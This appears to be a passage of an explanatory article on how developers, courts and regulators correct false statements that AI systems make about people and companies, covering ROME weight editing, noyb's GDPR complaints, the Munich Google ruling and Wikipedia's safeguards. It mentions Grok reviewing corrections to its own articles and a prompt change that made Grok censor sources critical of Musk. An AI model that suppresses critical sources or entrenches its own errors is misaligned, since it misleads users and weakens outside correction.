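Blocking a name can also remove true statements, including those about other people with that name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

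OpenAI has since added two more precise methods. It can block a single detail about a public figure while leaving the rest, and it can prompt the model to search the web when somebody asks about a person who has requested a correction. OpenAI told the regulators that the second method effectively addresses the risk of inaccurate answers. Its own tests give this some support, since GPT-5-Thinking's hallucination rate when writing biographies was 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. But those biographies were of notable people, and a search may find little about a private person. The regulators considered the new measures but didn't assess the later models.

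### Repairing the system and its model

Developers can correct a wrong answer in several ways, but each can leave part of the problem in place or cause a new one.

| Repair | What it may leave wrong | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Update or remove a page in the index | What the model learned in training | Removing a page also removes its correct statements |
| Add an instruction to the system prompt | The weights, and products that use a different prompt | The instruction may affect unrelated answers |
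| Edit the weights | Other facts that depend on the corrected one | Damage to unrelated knowledge |
| Train a new model on corrected data | Copies of the mistake that the developer missed | New mistakes, at great expense |

An instruction such as Anthropic's notice about its suspended models is quick to add to a prompt, but a prompt can't hold a correction for every false statement a model might make.

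Editing the weights sounds like the most direct repair. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method called ROME, and in one of their demonstrations they edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME treats part of the model as a store of associations. A list of numbers k, representing the subject, goes in, and the model multiplies it by a matrix of weights W to get another list, v, representing what it associates with that subject. To attach a new association v* to the subject k*, ROME replaces W with

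W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ / (uᵀk*), where u = C⁻¹k*

C summarises the inputs this part of the model usually receives, and including it keeps the change to other subjects small. Multiplying W′ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, so the new association is exact for that one input.

The correction may not carry over to related questions, however. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edits like these often did not change a model's answers about facts that follow from the edited one. After an edit giving 15 May as the date the tower opened to the public, a model might still answer that visitors went up on the day of the inauguration. Making many edits to one model can also damage its general abilities. Outsiders can try the method on a model with open weights, but that corrects only their own copy.

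Replacing the model is more thorough because it takes the old weights out of service, along with any errors they contained. OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and told the Canadian regulators that it now masks identifying information in its data before training. But if a false date is on hundreds of web pages, the next model will probably learn it too. A developer who corrected the old model by fine-tuning also has to check that the correction still works in the new one.

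### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles. Each article's history page keeps earlier versions, with the time of each edit and the account that made it, and editors discuss disputed points on a talk page. If somebody changed the Eiffel Tower's opening date to a wrong one, a reader could find out when, see whether the editor gave a source, and correct the date for everyone who opens the article afterward.

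An error can last for months even on a page that anyone can edit. In 2005 an anonymous editor wrote in Wikipedia's biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler that people had once suspected him of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations. The false claim stayed in the article for about four months. Other websites had copied the biography, so they had to remove the claim separately. A language model trained on an uncorrected copy would also need separate correction, but it has no page for users to edit.

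Grokipedia, which xAI launched in October 2025, is an encyclopedia written by Grok. By the end of that year, readers could suggest corrections but couldn't edit articles themselves, and Grok accepted or rejected each suggestion. This stops vandals from inserting false claims directly, and a model can review far more suggestions than a group of volunteers can.

Grok reviews suggested corrections to articles it wrote, so it may repeat its own mistakes. If it wrote "31 March" because it had learned that date in training, it may reject a correct suggestion for the same reason. Wikipedia's editors make mistakes too, but a person who disagrees with one editor can show the evidence to others. A system like Grokipedia would be more convincing if someone other than Grok heard appeals.

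### Complaints under data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. It also gives people the right to have errors about themselves corrected. The Vienna privacy group noyb has used these rules in two complaints against OpenAI.

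The first case, in April 2024, was about Max Schrems's date of birth. Schrems, who founded noyb, asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong one, and OpenAI told him this was impossible, Fortune (2024) reported. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said it could only block certain prompts. The Austrian authority attempted a settlement and later concluded that it could not decide the case alone. In January 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit. The timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending in late 2025.

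The second complaint concerned a much more harmful mistake. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It produced a false story in which he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The story included his real home town and the right number of sons. According to noyb (2025), he complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine.

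By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer. But noyb said the false information remained in the system, according to TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*. That is true of the original conversation, which still existed according to the complaint. It is less clear what remained in the model, because the story was probably never in the training data. More likely, the model generated it from common patterns in crime reports, so there may be no false record to delete. The model could still tend to produce such stories when it answers without searching.

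Ireland's authority has taken over the case from Norway's. noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending in late 2026, and its last entry is from June 2025. The law is also unsettled. According to Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. Holmen seems to have a strong case on that test, since the answer used his full name and read like a news report.

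In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that OpenAI hadn't given people an adequate way to correct information in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The federal commissioner considered the problem conditionally resolved because of OpenAI's newer measures. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that OpenAI also agreed to explain better, within six months, how users can challenge the accuracy of what ChatGPT tells them. The regulators' own report describes a narrower promise to give that explanation to people who ask for an export of their data, which many people with a complaint about an answer will never do.

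### Defamation suits

The Munich publishers couldn't use the GDPR because it protects people, not companies. They relied instead on a company's right to its reputation under German law, and on 28 May 2026 the court granted most of the interim injunction they wanted. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the court's theory of liability more remarkable than the falsehood.

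German courts usually hold a search engine responsible for another website's content only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule should apply to AI Overviews because they summarise other people's pages. The court disagreed and treated the Overviews as Google's own statements. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious company, and the first source listed didn't mention them, so the publishers had no website owner to sue for that claim. The court also noted that Google could have compared the Overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

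Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse the person who made it. It added that Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link, a point Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* also highlights. Since most people open few links, the court's view of readers seems more realistic than Google's.

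A court in the US state of Georgia gave more weight to warnings in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The two rulings apply different laws to different facts. Walters's case concerned one sceptical reader, while the Munich Overviews appeared in a public search engine.

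The injunction gives Google a stronger reason to keep its correction in place than a feedback button would, because each violation can cost up to €250,000. But it covers only the listed claims about these two companies, and it may be overturned, since Google said in June that it intended to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

### Could organised interests take over the corrections?

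Making answers easier to change also makes it easier for a company or political group to remove something true. Google made a related point in Munich by producing reviews and forum posts in which customers complained about the publishers' unfulfilled subscriptions and unjustified payment demands. The Overviews had still confused the publishers with another business, but a company could use a valid complaint about one false sentence to get fair criticism removed too.

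Wikipedia has long had this problem. In 2015 its editors blocked 381 accounts in a case known as Orangemoody. The people behind the accounts had taken money to create and protect articles, often from businesses whose drafts Wikipedia had rejected. The public record of edits helped volunteers connect the accounts but didn't prevent the scheme.

Keeping corrections private doesn't solve the problem, because the operator has interests of its own. In February 2025, for example, a prompt change made inside xAI caused Grok to censor sources critical of Musk.

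Some of Wikipedia's safeguards would suit answer systems. Paid editors must disclose who is paying them, and the site's guidelines ask people with a conflict of interest to propose changes on the talk page instead of editing the article themselves. Administrators can restrict editing of an article that is under attack. An answer system could require people who request corrections to declare any conflict of interest and provide a source they don't control. Corrections should also depend on the evidence rather than the number of complaints, because a firm could have its employees submit many complaints.

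A public log of corrections would let critics look for patterns, such as a company that keeps getting bad reviews removed. The log would need an exception for private individuals, because a full entry on Holmen's complaint would repeat the murder story beside his name. In such cases, the operator could publish only the type of error and the action taken, and let an independent auditor read the rest.
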